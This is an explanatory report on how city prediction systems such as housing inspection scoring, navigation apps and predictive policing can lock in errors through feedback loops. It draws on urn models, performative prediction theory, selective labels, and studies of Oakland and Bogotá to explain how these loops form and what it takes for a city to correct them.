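# Feedback loops in city AI systems and the loss of institutional capacity to correct them

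## What is a feedback loop in a city system, and what does it take to correct one?

City governments increasingly use automated systems to decide where to direct their staff's attention. A police department may use software to choose which streets officers patrol. Housing departments rank buildings for inspection, call centres sort residents' complaints by urgency, and welfare offices select claims or families to investigate. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared thirty American cases and found that municipal governments mostly use AI for everyday operations and dealings with residents, while federal agencies tend to use it for surveillance and enforcement. Inspection and patrol systems combine elements of both uses, since they schedule staff and also determine who comes under scrutiny.

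Many of these systems learn from the city's own records, which makes a feedback loop possible. A feedback loop exists when a system's output affects the data that later shape its output. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea from dynamical systems theory, the applied mathematics of how connected processes change over time. In that field, a system with such a return path is called "closed-loop" and one without it "open-loop". The term "feedback loop" is neutral, because a loop can either amplify an error or correct it.

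### An invented inspection office

Imagine an office that inspects rented housing in two districts, Mill and Harbour. In both, one building in five has a serious violation, and that rate stays constant. The office can make 50 visits a year. Last year, before it had any software, it made 30 visits in Mill and 20 in Harbour, only because the inspectors' depot is in Mill. The inspectors found six violations in Mill and four in Harbour.

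The office then buys a system that scores each district by its number of recorded violations. The office now makes forty visits to the district with the higher score and ten to the other. Inspectors choose buildings at random within each district, and in this simplified example they find exactly one violation in every five visits.

| Round | Records before (Mill / Harbour) | Visits | Violations found | Records after | Mill's share of records |
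|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 4 | 40 / 10 | 8 / 2 | 14 / 6 | 70% |
| 2 | 14 / 6 | 40 / 10 | 8 / 2 | 22 / 8 | 73% |
| 3 | 22 / 8 | 40 / 10 | 8 / 2 | 30 / 10 | 75% |

Mill began with 60% of the records and now has 75%. Every record is true, and yet the obvious conclusion from them, that Mill's housing is worse, is false. An accident of the depot's address has turned into three years of inspection results. (Mill's share levels off near 80% here; under harsher rules, which mathematicians study with urns of coloured balls, one district can end up with nearly all the visits.)

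Dividing violations by visits would reveal the mistake, since Mill's 30 violations from 150 visits and Harbour's 10 from 50 both work out to one violation for every five visits. This comparison is reliable only because the inspectors choose buildings at random. If they visited the shabbiest buildings in Mill and ordinary ones in Harbour, the rate per visit would be misleading too.

All the violations in the table are discovered incidents, which the city recorded because it sent someone to look. A tenant's call about mould is a reported incident. Reported incidents come from buildings that no inspector chose, but they are subject to under-reporting, where some problems reach the city late or never, at rates that differ between neighbourhoods. If Harbour's tenants keep quiet because they fear eviction, adding complaints to the score makes the feedback loop worse.

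The office also knows the true condition of only the buildings that someone chose to examine, a problem researchers call selective labels. Pagan and colleagues note that, similarly, an employer learns how good only the people it hired are, and a lender learns about repayment only from the people who got loans. The simplest way to learn about the other buildings is a random check, in which the office picks a building by chance, regardless of its score.

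### Three routes back into the data

In the example, the system changes the sample of buildings the city knows about, but not the buildings themselves. Pagan and colleagues call this a machine-learning model feedback loop, because each decision determines which new cases enter the data for the next model.

A system can also change what people do. Landlords in Mill, who now expect a visit, might repair their stairs, while landlords in Harbour neglect theirs. Prediction that changes the population or behaviour it predicts is called performative prediction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of house-price algorithms that influence real prices, which then feed the next round of predictions. Pagan and colleagues discuss a similar model for inspection, in which incidents increase at sites that get no inspection and decrease elsewhere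 in proportion to the inspections. Suppose violations fall to one building in ten in Mill and rise to three in ten in Harbour. The next 40 visits to Mill find four violations and the ten to Harbour find three. Mill still has the higher count, although a Harbour building is now three times as likely to be dangerous.

The last route is through inspectors' discretion, their authority to judge how a rule applies to a case. An inspector who knows that a building is in a high-scoring district may write up a loose handrail that she would elsewhere have handled by speaking to the landlord. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence, makes this more likely. The district's score then rises although neither the housing nor the number of visits has changed. In Pagan and colleagues' classification, the closest match is the feature feedback loop, in which a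 decision changes a person's measured characteristics but not the person.

These routes can operate at the same time, and we can't tell them apart from a count of violations alone. A growing number of violation records from Mill might be due to more visits, worse housing or stricter inspectors.

### A test for a loop

Four questions establish whether a system closes a loop through what the city sees:

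1. Does the output decide where the city looks?
2. Do staff record what they find there?
3. Do those records shape later outputs?
4. Do the cases that nobody examined stay out of the record?

For the invented office, the answer to each question is yes. If any answer were no, there would be no feedback loop. For example, if the score used only the age of each building and the city's register had the wrong dates for Harbour, inspectors would go to the wrong buildings every year and tenants would suffer, but the inspectors' findings would never change the score. There would also be no loop if the fire service visited every rented building annually and the office trained its system on those reports, because the new data wouldn't depend on what the system had recommended. Pagan and colleagues count such a case as open-loop, even if the model is retrained often.

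A biased or inaccurate system that fails the test has an error but no loop of this kind, which makes it easier to repair. Correcting the register is enough to fix the wrong dates. But if the office moved the depot to Harbour tomorrow, Mill would still lead by 30 to 10, because the records that the old schedule produced would still be in the file.

The fourth question is a matter of degree, since complaints and random checks reveal some unexamined cases. A loop can also run through people's behaviour, even where the city measures everything. Identifying that kind of loop requires asking whether people respond to the output and whether later data record their response.

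### Loops that correct themselves

Systems theorists call a loop that amplifies a disturbance "reinforcing" (or positive) and one that dampens it "balancing" (or negative). Pagan and colleagues simulated both helpful and harmful loops on a recommendation platform. In one run, two groups of users had the same average interest in an item, but the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round added accurate information about what users liked, and after 50,000 steps this error had nearly disappeared. In another run, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. The two groups started out nearly equal in size, but the loop shrank the one with less initial interest from 504 users in 1,000 to 89.

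Route guidance is a familiar loop that tends to balance itself. A navigation app predicts that a road is clear and recommends it. Drivers take it, the road fills up, speeds drop, and the app sends the next drivers elsewhere. The app can correct its prediction because it keeps receiving data from the road it misjudged. Harbour's low-scoring buildings produce less new data because a low score keeps most inspectors away.

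Even so, a balancing loop can be unstable, as Pagan and colleagues point out. If traffic data arrive late, for example, drivers may swing back and forth between two roads. A loop also corrects only the quantity that feeds back into it. If that quantity is travel time, a residential street can carry a steady stream of cars at an acceptable speed for years, and the loop will not respond to the noise or the danger to people crossing.

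Evidence from real traffic shows that recommendations change road conditions, which is half of this loop. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe an experiment by their employer, Google, in ten American cities. Over six months, Google Maps alternated between days of normal routing and days on which it steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city. Fewer than 2% of observed trips received a different recommendation, but speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2%, and by about 0.35% across all the affected segments, including those that took the diverted cars. This is Google's own account, and it covers speed, fuel and emissions but not noise, safety or the effects on people living beside the roads that took the diverted cars.

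Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who follow an app from none to all. At full adoption, the number of road segments in use fell by up to 14%. Traffic moved towards highways and main arteries, and in Florence the share of carbon dioxide emissions on these roads rose from about 18% to 36%. The researchers describe the full loop, from traffic to recommendation to route choice and back to traffic, but did not simulate it. They requested routes for typical traffic conditions, so jams in the simulation did not affect the app's recommendations. They expect a live loop to make the concentration worse, which is a reasonable but untested conjecture.

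Residents tend to complain of the reverse, that apps move cars from main roads onto local streets. In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) screened 3,052 news articles and analysed the 90 that described a distinct incident. In 59 of them, the apps had diverted traffic onto residential routes or shortcuts.

The study is good evidence of what residents experience but weak evidence of the scale of the problem, because it counts newspaper articles rather than cars. A street enters the data only if people complained, a newspaper printed the complaint and the story named navigation technology as a cause. Schade and colleagues discarded many stories about shortcut traffic that did not name it. The study therefore has its own selective labels: it misses busy streets where residents did not complain and streets where the apps reduced traffic. It also does not measure how much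 traffic rose anywhere, or how much of any rise the apps caused.

Traffic counts would be the natural remedy, but they can be wrong too. In *‘Rat-running’ increases on residential UK streets as experts blame satnav apps* (2020), one of the 90 articles, Reid reported that traffic on London's quiet C roads had doubled since 2008. Reid relied on government statistics, which at the time put traffic on all of London's minor roads at 6.6 billion vehicle miles in 2009 and 10.4 billion in 2019. The Department for Transport's *Minor road traffic estimates review* (2022) changed both figures to 8 billion, which eliminated the increase. Schade and colleagues, publishing two years after the revision, still list Reid's article under congestion. The flat total doesn't rule out an effect from the apps, since cars may have moved from one minor road to another.

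### The capacity to correct

The error in the London figures grew without a feedback loop, because the estimates did not determine where the department counted cars. The case is still useful because it shows an institution finding its own mistake. A city's capacity for correction has four parts: the ability to notice an error, find its cause, deliver the service without the system, and change or end the system. A city may have only some of these.

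People can notice an error only if the new figures differ from what they expected. The Department for Transport counts traffic at a fixed sample of minor roads each year. Errors in such a sample accumulate, so once a decade the department takes a much larger sample and resets the series, much as random checks would reset the file on Harbour. In 2019 the reset was larger than before, which prompted the review. The invented office has no comparable signal, because its inspectors go where the score is high and find violations there every year. Doubt has to come from outside the loop, perhaps from a tenants' group or an inspector who happens to know Harbour.

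Diagnosing an error requires access to the method and, usually, a second source of data. The Department for Transport, which had both, compared its count sites with satellite-positioning records from more than 100,000 vehicles. It found that the 2019 sample contained more busy roads than the 2009 one (61% against 56%), so the ten-year check had itself introduced part of the error. The review also removed 46 sites from the 2009 sample, often because the person counting had stood on a busy road parallel to the intended one. The Independent's *Department for Transport data used for low-traffic schemes revised down* reports that the inflated figures had already helped to justify low-traffic neighbourhoods, which restrict through traffic on residential streets.

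Towns that struggle with navigation apps are in a weaker position. Many mayors and traffic managers saw the extra cars and wanted the apps to suggest only highways and main roads, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how the apps calculate a route, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*. Dedyaev argues that cities have a similar problem with systems they pay for themselves, because private vendors build and run them with little local oversight. Dedyaev bases this argument on earlier literature and does not count how many cities could audit their own software.

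It is easy to overlook the ability to work without the system while the system is running. If the score went offline on Monday, the office would have to plan 50 visits by hand. After three years without doing so, the staff may have lost the skill (deskilling), and older inspectors may have left without writing down what they knew about Harbour's landlords. An office in that state could fully understand its error and still keep the software, because it could not carry out inspections without it.

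Changing or ending a system takes authority over it. Google could alter its routing on alternate days and measure the difference, but a town controls only its roads. In the articles that Schade and colleagues collected, governments closed streets, banned turns and put up signs, and 19 of the 26 government measures tested reportedly worked. Residents tried measures such as home-made signs and false accident reports, and succeeded in one of six attempts. The inspection office is better placed because it can cancel its contract, but it would still have to decide what to do with the file, in which Mill leads by 30 violations to 10.

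## How can a system trained on its own findings lock in an error?

The invented inspection office followed a fixed rule, so anyone could work out the result by hand. Real patrols and inspections also involve luck, which might cancel out an early error or preserve it. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) settled which of these happens in a simple model of predictive policing, the use of past crime records to decide where officers patrol.

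Their model is an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Every day follows the same steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour.
2. If she discovers a crime, she adds one more ball of that colour.
3. If she finds nothing, the urn stays as it was.

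An area with 60% of the records therefore has a 60% chance of the next patrol. The conditions favor the system because the officer discovers crime at the area's true rate, treats both areas alike and records everything correctly, and the crime rates never change. At first, the urn contains only discovered incidents.

### Two areas with the same crime rate

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, and the urn starts with six balls for A and four for B. The officer has a 60% chance of patrolling A, so the next new ball has a 60% chance of being A's. If it is A's, A's share rises to 7/11, or about 64%. If it is B's, A's share falls to 6/11, or about 55%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average exactly 60%. Adding records doesn't tend to move the share towards 50%, because new records are, on average, split in the same wrong proportion as the existing ones.

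Each new ball also changes the share less than the one before. One more ball can move the share by several points in an urn of ten, but by less than a hundredth of a point in an urn of 10,000. The share therefore settles at a value determined by luck in the early draws. Using an earlier theorem about urns, Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, Beta(nA, nB), where nA and nB are the starting numbers of balls. The distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Its average is A's starting share, and it becomes narrower as the starting numbers grow.

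For six and four, the average is 60% and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is about 15 percentage points. For reasons unrelated to crime, Area B has about one chance in four of ending up with most of the patrols, although it started behind, and Area A has about one chance in twelve of ending up with more than 80%.

Starting with more records doesn't correct the error. With 600 and 400 starting records, the standard deviation of the long-run share shrinks to 1.5 points, so the share will almost certainly be close to 60%, even though each area has half the crime. If the officer instead chose her area each morning by tossing a fair coin, and nothing else changed, the new records would approach an even split.

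### Two areas with slightly different crime rates

Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 10/21 of them, or 47.6%, to A. But Ensign and colleagues prove that the system eventually sends all of them to B.

This happens because A's share of new records is always a little smaller than its share of the urn. If each area has 100 balls, for instance, A holds 50% of the urn but has only a 47.6% chance of gaining the next ball. As A's share of the urn falls, so does its share of patrols, which reduces its share of new records again. The decline doesn't stop at 47.6%, because at that point A's chance of gaining the next ball is only about 45%.

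"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. The theorem does not give a speed, so the following figures are the report's own calculation. Ignoring luck, each area's records grow in proportion to the records it already has, multiplied by its crime rate. It follows that

nA / nA0 = (nB / nB0)^(rateA / rateB)

where nA0 and nB0 are the starting numbers. With 100 records each to begin with, A's share develops as follows:

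| Records in the urn | Rates of 10% and 11% | Rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 41% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 36% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 31% | 1% |
| *Share in proportion to crime* | *47.6%* | *33.3%* |

In the 10% and 11% case, a million records would take more than nine million patrols, or over 25,000 years for the model's one officer. Getting A's share down to 10% would take about 3.5 trillion records. Janson (2024) supports this slow pace with a proof, in *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns*, that in urns of this family, including those with random and unequal additions, the number of balls of each colour grows roughly as a power of the number of draws. For A that power is 10/11, so the ratio of A's records to B's halves only when the number of patrols grows about 2,000-fold.

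The 10% and 11% example is correct but a poor guide to what a city would see within a few years. The danger comes sooner when the rates are further apart. At 10% and 20%, A's share falls to a tenth after about 48,000 patrols. A force with 100 patrols a day would reach that point in about 16 months. When the rates are equal, the original imbalance persists from the first day.

Whether sending every patrol to B is a mistake depends on the department's goal. If the department only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible, and patrols in B never became less productive, B would be the right place for every patrol. Ensign and colleagues instead assume that each area's share of the police should match its share of the crime. They justify this briefly, with the case of a force just large enough to stop all crime. Under either goal, it would be a mistake to read the file as a measure of crime,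 because area A has nearly half of the crime but ends up with almost none of the records.

### Adding residents' reports

Police files also contain reported incidents, and residents of A can call the police on a day when the officer is in B. Ensign and colleagues include these reports with weight wr and discovered incidents with weight wd, where the two weights sum to one.

Let x be A's share of the file, and therefore also its chance of a patrol. Write dA and dB for the rates at which patrols discover crime, and rA and rB for the rates at which residents report it. On an average day:

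- A's records grow by x·wd·dA + wr·rA.
- B's records grow by (1 − x)·wd·dB + wr·rB.

The share stops moving when A's part of the new records equals x. Rearranging gives

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + wr·rA = 0

where Δ = wd(dB − dA) measures the difference in discoveries and R = wr(rA + rB) measures the total flow of reports.

If discovered and reported incidents have equal weight and residents report crime at its true rate, the equation for rates of 10% and 20% reduces to x² − 4x + 1 = 0, and A's share settles at 26.8% instead of the correct 33.3%. For rates of 10% and 11%, it reduces to x² − 22x + 10 = 0, and the share settles at 46.4% instead of 47.6%. The reports reduce a complete takeover to a moderate error because A's residents keep adding records even if no officer comes. The size of the error depends on the weights. If a discovered incident counts nine times as much as a reported one, A's share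 in the 10% and 20% case falls to 8.9%.

These figures assume that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and see considerable evidence against it. If crime is equally common in both areas but people in B report it half as often as people in A, the equation shows A's share settling at two thirds, which is its share of the reports. Patrols don't correct this, because they find crime at the same rate in both areas, so their records only reflect how the department divided them.

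The errors from under-reporting and feedback can also partly cancel out. If B has twice as much crime as A but its residents report only half of it, both areas produce the same number of calls, and reports alone would split the patrols evenly. When discovered incidents are included at equal weight, A's share settles at 38%, closer to the correct 33.3%. A city could rely on this only if it knew the reporting gap, and then it could adjust for the gap directly.

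### A simulation with Oakland's records

To try the model on realistic numbers, Ensign and colleagues used data from Lum and Isaac's earlier study of Oakland, California. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents (609) first with the runner-up (379) and then with a randomly chosen area (7). For the "true" rates, they used estimates of drug use based on public health data: 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day, respectively. The top area had 87 times as many records as the random one, but only about one and a half times as much estimated drug use.

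On those estimates, the top area should get 56.7% of the patrols when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random area. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, when the urn was updated only with discovered incidents, the top area's share moved towards 100% in both pairings. When reported incidents were included at equal weight, the error was smaller, but the shares still settled at the wrong values, which are about 60% and 66% according to the equation above.

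In these runs, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate software that uses only recent records. Deleting old records clears out old mistakes, but it also stops the file from growing, so new records don't lose influence over time and the drift doesn't slow down as it does in the table. If A's last record expires in a system without reports, A never gets another patrol, so it can never produce another record.

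Ensign and colleagues then replaced the urn with an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles and other cities used. In PredPol, each crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in its area, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The researchers ran 300 year-long simulations, retraining the system each simulated day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the correct shares. Adding a large number of reported incidents did not reliably prevent this.

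This was a computer simulation, and its "true" rates are estimates. It shows that records like Oakland's, fed into software like PredPol, can sustain the loop under favourable assumptions about police behaviour, but it did not examine what happened in cities that used such software.

### Why the number of visits matters

The urn model goes wrong because it counts discovered incidents without accounting for how many patrols went to each area. If 90% of patrols go to A, about 90% of discovered incidents will come from A even when crime is equally common in both areas. Ensign and colleagues base their proposed correction on this observation. A department that also logged its patrols could divide each area's incidents by its patrols. It would get about 10% for A and 11% for B, however unevenly it had sent its officers.

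It would need roughly 7,500 patrols in each area to distinguish a real difference between rates as close as 10% and 11% from chance. Officers would also have to see a typical sample of each area, as the inspectors did in Mill and Harbour. But the department could in principle find and correct an error of this kind from its own files, as long as it keeps the patrol log as well as the incidents.

Many city systems predict a risk for each building or person from its characteristics, rather than just keeping a count for each district, and analysts periodically retrain them on new outcomes. Even if such a system uses rates instead of counts, it can go wrong because people respond to its predictions or because it has outcomes only for the cases that someone examined.

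### Retraining when people respond

In the urn, crime continues at the same rate whatever the officer does. The theory of performative prediction, which dates from 2020, drops that assumption. Its central object is the distribution map, which assigns to each possible model θ the data D(θ) that the world will produce once that model is in use. Retraining then means picking the model with the lowest average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on the data that the current model has produced:

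θ(next) = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ(now))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data produced by its deployment returns the same model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe such a model as one that shapes the data so that its predictions look optimal in hindsight.

Suppose the housing office publishes a single number, the predicted share of buildings with a violation. Landlords respond by making repairs, so the actual share is 30% minus half the prediction. A prediction of 30% leads to an actual share of 15%. The office retrains its model and predicts 15%, landlords make fewer repairs, and the share rises to 22.5%. The next rounds give about 18.8%, 20.6% and 19.7%. The predictions approach 20%, the only prediction that matches the share it produces.

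This can fail if landlords react more strongly. Suppose the actual share is 44% minus 1.2 times the prediction. A prediction of 20% would still come true, but an office that starts at 30% will next predict 8%, then 34%, then 3%, moving further from 20% each time.

The general theorem sets a limit on the strength of the reaction. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ / γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, which retraining follows. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of its minimum, and so how firmly the data determine the best model. If the ratio is below one, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by that ratio or less. In the landlord example with squared error, β and γ are equal, so only the strength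 of the reaction matters. It is 0.5 in the version that settles and 1.2 in the version that doesn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if the sensitivity limit or either of the two conditions on the loss fails.

City agencies often exceed the sensitivity limit because they act on cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo discuss public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a pupil gets help, so the actual chance of graduating jumps at the threshold. In the simplest case, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. A housing office would face this case with a building that is inspected and repaired whenever the model predicts trouble, and deteriorates whenever it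 doesn't. No prediction matches the outcome it leads to, so if the office retrains on the latest outcome, its predictions will alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Farina and Perdomo's main result is that randomisation restores stability. If the agency uses any "no-regret" training method, keeps the successive models and picks one at random for each use, the mixture becomes stable, however people respond. A no-regret method is one whose average loss, over time, becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They conclude that common training methods naturally prevent runaway feedback loops.

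This is consistent with what Ensign and colleagues found, because the two papers use "runaway" for different things. In performative prediction, a loop is runaway when the model keeps changing because it never fits the data it produces. In the urn, the problem is that the model fits its data perfectly. With equal crime rates, every split of patrols is stable, since a department that sends 80% of its patrols to A will get 80% of its discovered incidents from A. With unequal rates, sending everyone to B is stable too, because every discovered incident then occurs where the model predicted it. A model can therefore stop changing either because it is right or because its predictions prevent the collection of data that would show it is wrong.

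Even with complete data, a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. In the landlord example, a prediction of 40% would bring violations down to 10%. Retraining would discard that forecast because it was wrong, but tenants would be safer under it than under the accurate forecast of 20%. A stable model can also be a poor one when judged only by its own loss. When people respond weakly to predictions, the stable model is close to the best achievable one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all, once each model's effect on the data is counted. In that example, people's reactions can be strong enough to make the stable model the worst one and still weak enough for retraining to converge. An office in this position would arrive at the worst model by following the standard procedure, and its numbers would look reassuring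 because they were settling.

### Retraining only on the cases someone examined

The convergence theorem assumes that the agency sees the outcome of every case, but inspectors see only the buildings they enter. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies an agency that applies a cutoff, learns the outcomes only for cases above it and retrains on those. The paper proves that after a single round, the new model can be as far from the model that full data would give as the range of allowed models permits, and that this range can be arbitrarily wide.

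The proof uses an example with two kinds of case, which can be adapted to housing. Suppose 90% of a city's buildings are terraces, 10% are towers, and all have violations. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. A tower's score is θ and a terrace's score is −θ. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities, and a score of zero corresponds to 50%. The office inspects every building with a score of zero or more.

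If the office knew all the outcomes, it would choose θ = 0. Any higher value correctly raises the predicted risk of the towers but also lowers that of the terraces, which are nine times as common and have violations too. Suppose the office instead starts with θ slightly above zero. Terraces get negative scores, so inspectors visit only towers, and they find a violation in every one. A higher θ always fits these data better, so the next round of training raises it to B.

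With B = 5, for example, the retrained model gives a tower a 99.3% chance of a violation and a terrace a 0.7% chance. Its predictions look almost perfect on the buildings that the office inspects, but for nine buildings in ten they are nearly as wrong as the model allows. More rounds don't change this, because inspectors never enter a terrace.

In this example, nobody responds to the model and the buildings stay the same, so the error comes entirely from the selective labels. Dividing by visits would help with the urn's error but not this one, because the office has an accurate rate for towers and no visits to terraces to divide by.

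The example is deliberately extreme. It proves that retraining on examined cases can fail completely, not that it usually does. A model with a separate setting for the overall level of risk would do better, and an office that began at exactly zero would inspect every building and continue to do so. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that saw repayments only from the applicants it had accepted, over 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. Retraining only on accepted applicants ended up further from the stable model than the robust method they propose. A method that reused data from earlier rounds, originally designed to speed up convergence, did almost no better than plain retraining, which makes sense because the earlier data also left out rejected applicants.

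### When biased searches lower a group's score

In the examples so far, heavier scrutiny of an area has led to more scrutiny, but *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that it can also have the opposite effect. In their model, police search a pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband seems high enough, and biased officers apply a lower threshold to African Americans. Officers also notice things that aren't recorded, such as how nervous someone looks. An analyst uses the search results to train a model to predict who is carrying contraband. The more biased the officers were, the lower the risk the model assigns to African Americans. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

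An invented example shows how it works. Take two groups of 100 pedestrians each. In both, 20 people look nervous, and ten of these carry contraband. The other 80 look calm, and four of them carry it. The true rate is therefore 14% in each group. In the group that police treat fairly, they search only the 20 nervous people and find contraband on half of them. In the other group they search all 100 and find it on 14. The file doesn't record who looked nervous, so what a model makes of these searches depends on what the analyst asks it to predict:

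| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Over-searched group | Fairly treated group | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search finds contraband | Only those searched | 14% | 50% | Reversed |
| Police search the person | Everyone | 100% | 20% | Inherited |
| Police search and find contraband | Everyone | 14% | 10% | Inherited |

The top row shows the reversal. The model's figure for the fairly treated group is too high, because its training data include only the members of that group who had aroused suspicion. Its figure for the over-searched group is correct, because police searched everyone in that group.

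In the bottom row, the analyst has counted everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. The urn model likewise counts nothing in places where no officer went. An incident enters a file of discovered incidents only when police search and find something, so more searches can only add to the file. The urn model and the reversal result are therefore compatible. Bias passes through when it changes what the model is trained to predict, and it reverses when it changes only which cases are in the training data.

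Reversal requires that the analyst have outcomes only for the people searched, that the bias work through a lower threshold for searching, and that officers act on information missing from the file. If the file contained everything they knew, a lower threshold would not change the predicted risk of people with the same recorded characteristics. The result compares more biased officers with less biased ones, so it shows the direction in which bias shifts the predictions, but not that the predictions are fair. Reversal can also fail if the model is not allowed to use race, depending on how well the other characteristics reveal it.

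Rambachan and Roth tested their predictions on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They simulated different degrees of bias by deleting searches so that African Americans made up between 80% and 95% of those that remained. They treated the officer's stated reason for each stop as the information missing from the file. As the simulated bias increased, the number of African Americans in the top half of predicted risk fell when the model predicted finds among searched people, and rose when it used either of the other two targets. Because the variation in bias was artificial, the test confirms the mechanism but does not measure how often cities meet its conditions.

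The reversal result assumes that officials record outcomes accurately, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a city. If officers ignore contraband on some people, or an inspector writes up a loose handrail only in a high-scoring district, the recorded outcomes are biased and the result no longer applies.

Rambachan and Roth also consider only one round of training, whereas a feedback loop continues. In the pedestrian example, suppose police now search everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Going by the table's top row, they will search everyone in the fairly treated group and find contraband on 14% of them, so the next model will have the right figure. An overestimate like this leads to searches that correct it, but an underestimate doesn't, because a low score keeps officials away, as it kept them away from the terraces. With raw counts, even the overestimate survives, because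 each extra search can add another find to the records.

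## Has predictive policing produced the loop in real cities?

Much of the evidence from real cities concerns one product, PredPol. Its makers published the method, so researchers could run it on a city's crime records without the company's help. The researchers could not see where officers went in response to the real forecasts, so they had to simulate the police response or leave it out.

### Drug crime in Oakland

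In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined how far Oakland's police records differed from actual drug crime. They estimated the number of drug users in each square of a city map by combining a 2011 national health survey, which asks people about their drug use, with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and varied mainly with how many people lived in each square. But in the 2010 police records, two largely non-white, low-income areas, one in West Oakland and one around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

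The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records to pick squares for extra patrols on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

Each forecast in the first run used the crimes that Oakland's police had recorded. The simulated patrols added nothing to those records, so the run contained no feedback loop. Its result shows that uneven crime records lead to uneven forecasts. Lum and Isaac tested the loop in a separate run, where they assumed that police would find 20% more crime in every targeted square and added those crimes to the records. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares then exceeded the rate elsewhere by more than it had in the first run.

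The 20% is an assumption, so the second run shows how the algorithm responds if patrols find more crime, but not whether they do. This assumption also keeps the loop mild by setting a limit that the urn model doesn't have. The extra crimes are always a fifth of the real ones, so even a square that the algorithm targets every day ends up with at most a fifth too many records.

In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum responded to critics who said that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. She replied that the Oakland file also included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest. Others objected that people do not always use drugs at home, where the estimates placed them. Lum defended the estimates as a reasonable proxy and added that the loop does not depend on them. Even a perfectly representative file becomes unrepresentative, she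 argued, once police find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them.

That reply is right about the mechanism. The objection that PredPol does not forecast drug crime is harder to dismiss, because without drug crime the loop may never start. An officer on patrol can discover drug possession that nobody would have reported, but she will rarely learn of a stolen car before its owner does. The Markup (2021), a newsroom that investigates technology, also pointed out that the Oakland study used none of PredPol's actual predictions.

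### Victims' reports in Bogotá

PredPol's makers said they did not use arrests or drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said their crime data came from victims. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether victims' reports alone would give a fair forecast.

They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and publishes results for each of the city's 19 urban districts. In the first half of 2014, 5% to 18% of residents were victims of a crime, depending on the district, and 13% to 33% of those victims told the police. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match these rates and deleted the ones that victims would not have reported. They trained one model of PredPol's type on all the crimes and another on only the reported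 ones. Every day for 189 days, each model picked the 50 square kilometres with the most predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city. They repeated the exercise 50 times.

The model gave each district about the right number of hot spots when trained on every crime, but when trained on reported crimes it gave Usaquén, on average, only 20.4% of the right number. Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the survey and the lowest rate of reporting. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126.1% of the right number. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, a low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it.

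The obvious correction is to divide each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This made the number of hot spots per district more accurate, but often did not improve their locations. Every square in a district gets the same correction, although chance and local differences leave more crime unreported in some squares than in others. Correcting each square separately would require surveys in hundreds of small areas, and few cities have reporting rates even for whole districts.

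Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate patrols, so their study shows an error without a feedback loop, like the wrong building dates in the invented inspection office. The error would stay the same from year to year unless residents changed how often they called the police. The study still matters for the argument about loops because it shows that the easiest defence, keeping officers' discoveries out of the model, is not enough. This avoids the feedback that Lum and Isaac simulated, but the model still has the gaps in what residents report.

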